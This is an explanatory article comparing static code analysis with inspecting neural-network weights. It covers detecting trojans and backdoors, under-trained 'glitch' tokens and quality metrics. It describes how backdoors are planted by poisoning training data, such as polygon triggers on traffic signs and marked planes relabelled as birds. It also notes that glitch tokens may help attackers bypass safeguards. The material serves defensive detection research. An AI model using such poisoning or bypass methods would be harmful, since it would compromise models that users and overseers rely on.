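# Weight-level analysis of neural networks compared with static program analysis

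## What does a static analyzer do, and what would it read in a neural network?

Static program analysis examines a computer program without running it on concrete inputs. Programmers have used static analysis tools since the 1970s to find mistakes in source code, which works because many mistakes have a recognisable written form. A trained neural network has no comparable text to read. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the billions and are set by an automatic training procedure rather than written by a person. Many organisations use networks that others trained, without seeing the data or the training process. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for inspecting the finished model. It is the final report of a programme on hidden malicious behaviour in AI models run by IARPA, the research agency of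 the US intelligence community.

### A pointer used before its check

A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. It may also hold the special value null, which means that it points at nothing, and a program that follows a null pointer usually crashes. Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, discuss a function from a 2001 version of the Linux kernel which, without one irrelevant declaration, begins like this:

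```
1: struct mxser_struct *info = tty->driver_data;
2: if (!tty || !info->xmit_buf)
3:     return (0);
```

Line 1 follows the pointer `tty` to fetch a field. Line 2 then tests whether `tty` is null (the exclamation mark means "not"). The two lines are inconsistent, because if `tty` can be null, line 1 may crash before the test runs, and if it can't, the test is useless.

The checker that Engler and colleagues built finds the conflict by keeping a set of facts about each pointer as it reads the function. On entry, the set for `tty` is empty. At line 1 the checker adds "not null", because the programmer must have assumed this to write the line. The test on line 2 makes sense only if `tty` could be either null or not null, but the set already contains "not null" on the only path there, so the checker prints a warning. Where two branches meet again, it takes the union of the facts from both.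 The checker doesn't run the function or need an actual value of `tty`. It also doesn't need the hardware, which matters for device drivers because a typical site owns only a handful of the devices that an operating system supports. *Experiences Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs*, by Ayewah, Hovemeyer and colleagues, defines static analysis as examining code without input data and without executing it.

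A compiler may delete the late test as redundant because line 1 has already followed the pointer. In 2009 this form of code turned up in tun, a Linux network driver, where local users could exploit the fault to gain privileges (GCVE, 2009).

### Pattern matchers and sound analyzers

Stephen Johnson of Bell Labs released Lint, an early checker for the C language, in 1978, and programmers still call such tools linters. FindBugs did similar work for Java. Its makers, Hovemeyer and Pugh (2004), in *Finding Bugs is Easy*, gave the central notion a name: a bug pattern is a code idiom that is likely to be an error. One of their examples comes from the programming environment Eclipse, where a line tests `c == null && c.isDisposed()`. The author had typed "and" for "or". With "and", the program evaluates the second half only when `c` is null, which is the one case in which it must fail. A fairly simple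 detector found 54 null-pointer bugs of this sort in Eclipse 3.0, a mature product with many users. (The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness, has an entry for the null dereference too.)

The rule against following null pointers comes with the language. Most rules in a large system do not, and Engler and colleagues consider ignorance of the rules, rather than any lack of clever technique, the biggest obstacle to finding bugs. Their remedy is to count. If code that takes a lock, which keeps two threads from changing the same data at once, releases it again in 999 cases out of 1,000, then the remaining case is probably a mistake, even though nobody wrote the rule down. They rank such cases by

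z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of places in which the rule could apply, e is the number that obey it, and p₀ is an expected rate, typically 0.9. For 999 out of 1,000 this gives about 10.4. For three out of four it gives −1, which puts the warning far down the list. Deviation from common practice thus serves as evidence of error without any prior knowledge of what is correct, an idea that will matter for networks, where prior knowledge of that kind is scarce.

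Coverity turned a research tool from this line of work into a commercial product in 2002. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) reports that by the end of 2009 about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code among them, had licensed it. The paper says the product did not verify the absence of errors. It skipped constructs that caused trouble, including whole functions or files in extreme cases. The paper states the consequence as a law of bug finding, "No Check = No Bug", meaning that the tool finds no bugs in code it does not check.

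A sound analyzer never misses a violation of the property it checks, but it raises false alarms as a result. The usual method is abstract interpretation, which replaces each concrete value with a set that is certain to contain it. Suppose the analyzer has established only that x lies between 0 and 10. Then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 21, so dividing by 2x + 1 is safe for every possible input. Dividing by x − 4 triggers a warning, because the interval from −4 to 6 contains zero. The analyzer gives this warning even if another part of the program ensures that x is never 4, unless it can work that out too. Astrée, a tool for safety-critical C code such as flight software, can prove in this way that a program has no runtime errors. Bound propagation applies the same idea to neural networks.

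Better engineering cannot merge the two kinds of tool into a perfect one. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what programs do, meaning any question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, suppose a program P uses no pointers, and we add a last line that follows a null pointer. The new program makes a null-pointer error exactly when P ends. A perfect detector of null-pointer errors could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program ends, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

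Every tool must therefore miss some bugs, raise some false alarms, or restrict its scope to a narrower class of programs or to questions about the text alone. Bug patterns are properties of the text, so a tool may well find every instance of a pattern, but the theorem rules out those instances being exactly the bugs.

Dan Carpenter, a kernel developer, met this trade-off when he wrote two scripts to find more cases of the tun fault. The narrow script looked for pointers that code follows while setting up a local variable and tests afterwards. The broad script also looked for every other case of use before test. Carpenter (2009), in *smatch and tun.c*, reports 96 warnings from the narrow script, of which perhaps 40 per cent were real, and 685 from the broad one, of which perhaps 15 per cent were real. On those rough figures, the broad script found about 103 real faults instead of 38, but it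 also raised some 580 false alarms instead of 58. Most of the faults were trivial.

Commercial experience suggests that users will not tolerate the broad script. Bessey and colleagues found that when more than 30 per cent of reports are false, users stop believing the true ones, so they aimed for less than 20 per cent in their stable checkers. Limiting false reports can mean missing real bugs, and these go unnoticed until someone else checks the code. Hovemeyer and Pugh (2007) note in *Finding More Null Pointer Bugs, But Not Too Many* that FindBugs had reported only two of the nine null-pointer warnings that another firm reported in the web server Tomcat after auditing its own tool's output by hand.

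### A network as a list of numbers

A simple neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a second list b, and applies a simple function to each result, for instance replacing negative numbers with zero:

h = max(0, Wx + b).

The output h becomes the input of the next layer, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. Larger designs, including language models, add other operations, but matrices still hold most of their parameters. The models that the IARPA programme produced for its tests range from networks with a few small layers to ones with 9 billion parameters.

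Rice's theorem does not strictly apply here. It concerns programs that may run forever, whereas a forward pass through such a network is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so in principle any question about the network could be settled by trying every input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with the usual 256 levels per colour, the number of possible inputs has more than 360,000 digits. Trying them all would take too much computation, so an analyzer must still accept misses, false alarms or a narrow scope.

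The defect researchers have looked for most often in weights is the trojan, often called a backdoor. A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that a particular input feature, the trigger, activates. Reese and colleagues describe how their test teams planted trojans in traffic-sign classifiers. The teams pasted a coloured polygon onto some pictures of one sign, relabelled them as a different sign, and trained the network on the mixture. They also put polygons on other signs but left those labels correct, so that the network would learn to misclassify only the chosen sign and not react to the polygon alone. The resulting network classifies ordinary pictures well but misclassifies the chosen sign when the polygon is on it. In language models, the trigger may be a word or phrase.

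Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If 190 of 200 signs with the polygon receive the attacker's label, the rate is 95 per cent.

The definition of a trojan is less clear-cut than the null-pointer rule. A network that keeps mistaking one sign for another may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and Reese and colleagues say that false positives from this ambiguity were a problem throughout the programme. Ordinary training can also leave a network with exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted, such as an association between cows and grass. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans.

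Most detectors give each network a score, and the standard measure of their performance is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three trojaned networks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the trojaned network scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a detector that scored every trojaned network above every clean one would have an AUC of 1.0.

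AUC is not comparable with the percentages that Coverity worried about, which are shares of the warnings and so depend on how common the defect is. About half of the networks in the IARPA tests contained trojans. At that rate, a detector that catches 90 per cent of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones is right in nine alarms out of ten. If only one network in a thousand had a trojan, the same detector, with the same AUC, would be wrong in more than 99 alarms out of 100, an error rate that few of Coverity's customers would have accepted.

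Weight analysis also uses singular values. A matrix stretches its input by some amount along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and those amounts are its singular values. The two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 1 doubles the length of vectors along (1, 1) and sends vectors along (1, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 2 and 0. This isn't apparent from looking at the four identical entries. Similarly, a behaviour that depends on one particular direction in the input might show up in the singular values of a weight matrix even when no single weight looks odd.

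### Four levels of access

Methods for finding trojans differ in what the analyst must have access to, and claims about "analysing the model" often leave this unclear. Four levels of access are enough to classify the methods.

| Level of access | What the analyst holds | Nearest counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The suspect network's parameters | Checking one source file |
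| Weights with comparison models | The same, plus a trusted reference model or a population of other networks | Comparing two versions of a file, or finding the odd case among a thousand |
| Chosen inputs | The ability to run the suspect on inputs of the analyst's choice | Testing |
| Training data | The examples from which the suspect learned | Reading the source from which a compiler built a program |

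In weights-only analysis, an analyst judges a suspect network from its weights, with or without comparison models, and never runs the network. This literally meets the definition of static analysis. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes its method as weights-only and emphasizes that such methods need no prior knowledge of the trigger or of the model's outputs.

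Weight analysis depends heavily on which models are available for comparison. Two networks that start training from different random numbers end up with very different weights even if they behave alike. A fine-tuned network, which is an existing model trained a little further, stays close to its parent, so subtracting the parent's weights leaves mostly the change from fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues found that this drift was small in their later tests, which made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods that read weights. They also found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models with reference sets available, but was much less effective on large, complex ones.

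Trigger inversion needs chosen inputs. It searches for an input feature that makes the suspect network misbehave. This takes a lot of computation, but Reese and colleagues judge the method arguably the most successful in their competitions, especially as the models grew. The programme mostly left out training data because the buyer of a finished network seldom has any.

The null-pointer checker relied on names, which none of these levels supplies. The name `tty` appeared on both lines, so the tool could connect them to the same pointer. Engler and colleagues also used words such as "lock" and "alloc" in function names as clues to what the code was for. A weight has only a position in a matrix, and even that is partly arbitrary, because reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. The programming language also forbids dereferencing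 a null pointer, but the mathematics of a layer doesn't forbid any particular number. This leaves open what would serve as a bug pattern in a list of weights.

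## Which defects can be read directly from a network's weights?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and some of its weights correspond to specific tokens. Its first matrix, the embedding, holds a list of numbers for each token. Its last matrix, the unembedding, produces a score for each token, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. If an analyst can trace the weights in between back to these two matrices, those weights can be read as statements about words, and a reader can recognise some of the statements as mistakes.

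### Attention matrices as tables of words

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies much simpler transformers, with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers.

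An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head divides its attention among the tokens so far, and then adds to the scores of possible next tokens according to which tokens received the attention. For a network with one attention layer, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights so that each of these two operations became a single matrix:

query-key matrix = Eᵀ M E

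output-value matrix = U N E

Here E is the embedding, U is the unembedding, and M and N are the head's own weights. Both products have one row and one column for every token. Each entry of the query-key matrix measures how strongly a current token attends to an earlier one. Each entry of the output-value matrix measures how much an earlier token raises or lowers the score of a particular next token when the head attends to it.

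The multiplication also solves a problem with coordinates. Rotating all the numbers that pass between layers, along with the matrices that read and write them, would not change the model's behaviour, so a weight's position in its matrix is arbitrary. The rotation cancels out in the two products, which therefore don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

Together, the matrices describe patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, a gap, the current token and the next one. In one of their examples, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the score of "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament. They found such patterns by searching the matrices for large entries.

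Some of the patterns are wrong. Suppose a single head raises the score of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". Its effect on the next token has the form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c),

where a is the earlier token ("keep"), b the current one and c the next. The attention f₁ depends on the current token but not on the next, and the output f₂ depends on the next token but not on the current one. To take invented numbers, let "keep" receive 0.5 of the head's attention when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at", and let the output-value entries from "keep" be 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head then adds these amounts to the scores:

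| Current token | Next token "mind" | Next token "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| "at" | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The head also promotes "keep … in bay", and it promotes "keep … at mind" more than the correct "keep … at bay". Changing the head's weights would not fix this while keeping both correct phrases. Attention is never negative, so if both correct phrases gain, all four factors must be positive, and then both wrong phrases gain too. A second head could fix the fault by handling "at bay" separately, but a small network has few heads. Elhage and colleagues think the arrangement probably benefits the model on balance, but is also "in some sense, a bug". They saw it frequently, though they acknowledge choosing their examples with some care.

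This comes close to a bug pattern. It has a definite form, two large query-key entries and two large output-value entries that share an earlier token, so a program could list every instance. But the program could not identify which of the four phrases are errors, because nothing in the weights separates "in mind" from "in bay". The null-pointer checker of Engler and colleagues found a contradiction within the code, whereas here the weights are consistent and the conflict is with English usage.

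The tables also don't show how much the error matters in a real sentence. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the share that "keep" receives depends on the other words present. Another head, or the direct path from embedding to unembedding, may cancel the unwanted score. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these bugs reduce prediction accuracy, and they left open whether the bugs persist in larger models. Answering either question requires running a model on text.

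Size is another difficulty, since with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single output-value matrix has around 2.5 billion entries. Adding a second attention layer changes the problem because its heads take the output of the first layer's heads as input, and the network starts to resemble a program more than a set of lookup tables. MLP layers apply non-linear functions, so the weight matrices can't simply be multiplied together, and Elhage and colleagues had much less success with these layers.

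Later researchers have still projected individual weight matrices of larger models into the vocabulary. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reviews this work along with attempts to split matrices by their singular values. Splitting matrices this way revealed interpretable structure, but it cannot separate mechanisms in superposition, where a network packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions. It also treats each layer separately, though a mechanism may span several.

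### Tokens that training missed

A defect in the embedding is easier to find. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data but nearly absent from the model's gets a token whose weights are barely trained. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Such a token in the input may cause the model to hallucinate or produce garbled text, and attackers may be able to use it to bypass safeguards.

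*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how a token's absence from the training data should affect the weights. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs. The embedding of a missing token therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value. For most models, the indicator is the length of the embedding vector, and the tokens with the shortest vectors are the most likely to have been missing.

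Some models use one matrix for both input and output, which calls for a different indicator. Each training step changes every output embedding, because the model must learn to lower the scores of tokens that did not come next. Tokens that never come next all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take the average u of some embeddings that they know to be unused, and compute for each token's embedding e

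C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

A value near zero means e points the same way as u, so the token is probably under-trained. The analyst must supply the reference tokens, and bytes that never occur in standard encoded text are a convenient choice.

The indicators produce a ranking, with no natural cut-off. To confirm the candidates, Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2 per cent of each vocabulary and ran the model on repetitive prompts that make it reproduce an ordinary token with high probability. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on all of these prompts. Their main results cover 24 open-weight models, of which these are a selection:

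| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
| Jamba v0.1 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% |

Across all 24 models, 11,210 of 47,279 candidates were confirmed, or about 24 per cent. This figure can't be read like Coverity's false-alarm rate, because the candidates are a fixed quota, the top-ranked 2 per cent of tokens. A model with few bad tokens will have a low share of confirmed candidates even if the indicator ranks all the bad tokens at the top.

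OLMo v1.7 allows a better test because its training data are public. The indicators tracked how often each token occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran their prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 met the criterion. The 2 per cent of tokens ranked highest by the indicators included 175 of these, so testing only that 2 per cent would have found about 92 per cent of the confirmed tokens with a fiftieth of the tests.

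The results also fit the proposed cause. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, has almost none. For the code model StarCoder2, Land and Bartolo traced several long junk tokens to a single document showing how long a Java variable name can be.

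An analyst needs to know why an embedding vector is short to recognize it as a defect, and the reason depends on how the network was trained. The software behind GPT-NeoX applies weight decay only to weights in use, so the model's undertrained embeddings are short but not close to zero. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, and the length of its input embeddings did not help identify undertrained tokens. An analyst who has the weights but doesn't know the training recipe could miss such tokens.

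Running the model can also wrongly suggest that a token was missing from training. The embedding of Jamba's start-of-text marker clearly shows that the marker occurred in training, but the model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million as output. Land and Bartolo note that tokens that occur only as inputs can fail the prompts in this way, and that the weights are then more reliable evidence.

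Under-trained tokens would be the easiest of these defects to enter in a catalogue such as CWE. They have a location, a cause and a test, and developers can prevent them by matching the tokenizer's training data to the model's. An ordinary software check can find a related fault without examining the network, by converting each token to text and back and reporting any that do not come back as the same token. Google's Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported tokens of this kind.

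### The shape of the singular values

Most weight matrices have no rows that belong to words. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, looked instead for a numerical sign of good or bad training that would apply to any layer. Their tool, WeightWatcher, takes a weight matrix W and computes the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values of W. It then fits a power law to the upper part of their distribution:

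ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

The fitted exponent α describes how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. If α is 2, doubling λ makes eigenvalues of that size four times rarer, and if α is 6, it makes them 64 times rarer. Martin and colleagues expect a well-trained layer to have a low exponent, by analogy with physical systems whose parts are strongly correlated. Later users of the tool treat values from 2 to 6 as good and higher values as a sign of too little training.

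They tested the idea on hundreds of public models by comparing measures of the weights with the accuracies the developers had published. One measure, weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results over the layers. Within four groups of image classifiers, its ranking of the models closely matched their ranking by accuracy. The rank correlation (where 1 is complete agreement) was 1.0 for four DenseNet models and five ResNet models, 0.93 for six VGG models and 0.89 for nineteen further ResNets. A random ordering of four models would be right one time in 24, so the largest group is the most informative. It is also the only group where weighted alpha ranked the models better than the largest eigenvalue alone, which had a correlation of 0.79.

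The result closest to detecting a defect comes from comparing two OpenAI language models. The original GPT was trained on deficient data, while the later GPT2-small, with the same number of layers, was trained on more and better data. Many of GPT's layers have exponents (α) above 6, some as high as 12, while GPT2-small has none above 6. A lower weighted alpha should indicate a better model, but it is 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, because GPT also has some layers with abnormally small eigenvalues. Martin and colleagues therefore use plain α to diagnose poor training and weighted alpha to rank models that are already good.

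The meaning of α depends on the network's architecture. Martin and colleagues found that typical exponents differ between architectures and advised caution when comparing very different architectures. In a follow-up, *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found that measures of shape such as α worked well among models of the same depth but could fail on a pool of models with different depths. Measures of scale, such as the largest eigenvalue, behaved the opposite way.

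*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applied statistical tests to the singular values and found that the tail of their distribution did not follow a power law in most of the cases examined. A fitted exponent can still be a useful summary when the fit is poor, but the physical interpretation is then less justified.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) tests the measures more directly by changing a network's weights without changing its outputs. In a simple two-layer network, multiplying the first matrix by a positive number k and dividing the second by k leaves the outputs the same. But the largest eigenvalues change by factors of k² and 1/k², so the network's weighted alpha shifts by (α₁ − α₂) log k. Unless the two exponents are equal, the same network can be given any score by choosing k. Plain α does not change,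 because it depends only on ratios of eigenvalues.

The exponent α was less reliable in their experiments. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent. The average α in every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, well inside the good range. They then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. Many networks kept their accuracy, especially when the layer was in the middle, but the layer's α moved far outside the range. When they instead replaced a layer's weights with new random numbers, some networks lost much of their accuracy while α remained at about 5.

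α seems to carry some information about training when models are otherwise alike, but a score in the good range doesn't establish that a layer works, because random numbers that ruined a network also received a good score. A defender of α could reply that the restored layers really were untrained and that the network did not need them, but this does not explain the score the random numbers received.

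Mahoney and other researchers have since offered a statistical explanation for why such measures succeed. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive a score from the last layer only. With its one free setting at the optimum, the score is a constant plus

½ log (arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

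They report that it correlates strongly with test accuracy for image classifiers and for the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. The derivation assumes that the last layer fits its training data exactly, which is often untrue of large language models, and it drops terms that cancel only when comparing models trained on the same data. The result supports estimating model quality from eigenvalues under certain conditions, but it does not show that α works as a general test.

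The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how a team used the tool to track α through successive versions of a language model and guide training decisions. But even a reliable α would be only a quality score and would not show which inputs the network gets wrong. Developers have to run the model on test data to find those inputs, or to confirm that a poor score means poor performance.

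### Making more of the network readable

Ordinary weights are hard to read, so some researchers train networks to have few nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

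One circuit, which decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, with two, has a design fault. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far, so the signal weakens as the text grows. Two opening brackets average 0.2 among ten tokens but 0.02 among a hundred, which is less than a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did when they ran the complete model. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake, so the fault was not peculiar to sparse models.

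Of the examples here, this one most resembles a programmer spotting an error by reading code, though Gao and colleagues used more than the weights. They found the circuit by running the model on examples of the task and removing parts that made no difference. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, not counting some further components. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without task data, but they are more hopeful about a simpler circuit for closing quotation marks, whose parts have 41 connections in all.

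A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can each be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce readable versions of the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, with preliminary success on two simple tasks.

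Parameter decomposition takes an ordinary network and tries to split its weights into meaningful parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. A decomposition by singular values has the same form, but here there may be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. An optimisation procedure chooses the terms so that the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input. It also tries to remove the supposedly unnecessary terms in the most damaging combinations, and favours decompositions under which the output survives.

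Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whereas earlier versions had handled toy models and a single layer of a small language model. They found terms with recognisable roles, for instance in predicting "his" or "her". They also edited by hand the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the edits had the intended effect. This is some evidence that the terms are real mechanisms. But finding them requires data and many forward passes, so the method is not weights-only analysis, even though it produces a description of the weights.

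*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. The method ties each part of a weight matrix to features in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. Many different decompositions add up to the same weights, and the activations help to choose between them.

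## What marks does poisoning leave, and are they in the weights?

Attackers usually plant a trojan by poisoning the training data with mislabelled examples that contain a trigger. Poisoning can leave traces in a network's weights and activations. The best-known trace, the spectral signature, lies in the activations, although its name suggests a property of weight matrices. An analyst who holds only the weights therefore cannot look for it.

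### Spectral signatures need the training data

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, consider a developer who trains a network on data from an outside source. Suppose an attacker has added some pictures of planes to the data, changed one pixel in each, and labelled them as birds. The bird class now contains thousands of real birds and a few hundred marked planes. Because the pixel alone is enough to predict the label, training tends to amplify it, and the two groups move apart in the network's later layers. The method uses this separation to clean the data:

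1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run all the training examples of one class through it, and record the activations r of a late layer for each example.
3. Subtract the class average r̄ from each r.
4. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find v, the direction with the largest singular value, along which the examples vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((r − r̄) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking out 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the developer thinks possible.
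7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network on the remaining data.

For a small invented case, take four birds and one marked plane, with two activations each. The class average is (3, 1).

| Example | Activations | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 0) | (−2, −1) | 1 |
| Bird | (2, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Bird | (4, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Bird | (5, 0) | (2, −1) | 1 |
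| Marked plane | (3, 5) | (0, 4) | 16 |

In the third column, the squares of the first numbers add up to 10 and those of the second numbers to 20. The examples therefore vary most along (0, 1), and the plane gets by far the highest score. Without the plane, the birds would differ only in their first number, and v would be (1, 0).

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. When Tran and colleagues added marked cars to the cat class, the largest singular value of its activations rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the next largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. They also proved that the method can separate the two groups if

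(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. If 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and if 10 per cent are, about 8σ. These constants are loose, but a smaller group does have to stand further out to be found. On the raw pixels, the separation was too small for the method to work.

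In 16 selected runs with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to the training data, the networks put between 74 and 99.9 per cent of marked test images in the attacker's class. After the datasets were cleaned and the networks retrained, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Nine of the 16 cleaned datasets contained no poisoned images. The worst still had 57 of its 250, too few to plant the trojan again.

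The procedure removes examples from every class, whether or not the class is poisoned. With an assumed maximum of 250 poisoned images, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, but the developer cannot tell from the removals alone whether anyone tampered with the data.

Computing spectral signatures thus requires the training data and a forward pass for every example. Later versions have the same requirements. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes training a model on the suspect code and collecting its activations label by label. Other methods compute singular values of the weights themselves, for example to train classifiers that recognise trojaned networks. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) does this for LoRA adapters, which are small updates to a language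 model's weights that people share as separate files. These methods share little with the 2018 one except the mathematics.

### An outlier in the last layer

One trace of poisoning does lie in the weights. The last layer of an image classifier has a matrix with one row of weights per class, and the network computes a class's score by multiplying that row with the features from the layer before. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, found that the row of the attacker's target class tends to have an unusually high average weight. They measure how far it stands out with a statistic that the statistician W. J. Dixon proposed in 1950 for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

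Q = (largest average − second-largest average) / (largest average − smallest average).

Suppose seven of a network's eight rows have averages ranging from −0.03 to 0.01, and the eighth has an average of 0.05. Then Q = 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. This exceeds 0.468, the threshold in Dixon's tables for eight values at 90 per cent confidence, so the eighth row is an outlier and its class is the suspected target. The calculation needs no data, no forward pass and, if the analyst relies on the tables, no other networks.

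The way training changes the last layer explains why the outlier appears. When the network trains on an example with features z, the row Wᵢ of class i changes as follows:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η(yᵢ − pᵢ)z.

Here η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability the network gave to class i. The bracket is positive only for the labeled class. In most image classifiers the features cannot be negative, because the previous layer replaces negative numbers with zero. Each example therefore raises the average of the row for its label and lowers the averages of the other rows. In clean training, a row's average rises only on examples of its own class. A poisoned dataset also contains triggered images from every other class under the target's label, which keep many features of their true classes. These images raise the target row's average too, so it ends up above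 the rest.

Fields and colleagues tested the statistic on 676 networks from the IARPA programme, of which 174 were trojaned. The paper's introduction reports that it detected 98 per cent of the trojaned networks with under 4 per cent false positives. In the detailed results, these figures apply only to networks whose trigger was a coloured polygon, with a threshold of 0.38 for Q. The statistic worked less well when the trigger was an Instagram filter, which alters the whole image:

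| Trigger | Clean networks flagged | Trojaned networks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 3.8% | 2% |
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |

The paper gives inconsistent miss rates for filter trojans at a false-positive rate of 9 per cent. The figure in its text is 2 per cent, using a threshold of 0.3, but the figure in its table is 16.3 per cent. The thresholds were also chosen on the same networks used to measure the error rates, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is.

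Fields and colleagues tested whether the outlier arises because poisoning makes the target class larger. They used German traffic signs, whose classes vary widely in size. The target's row stood out whether its class had 210 training images or 2,250. The statistic made no errors across 20 clean and 40 trojaned traffic-sign networks.

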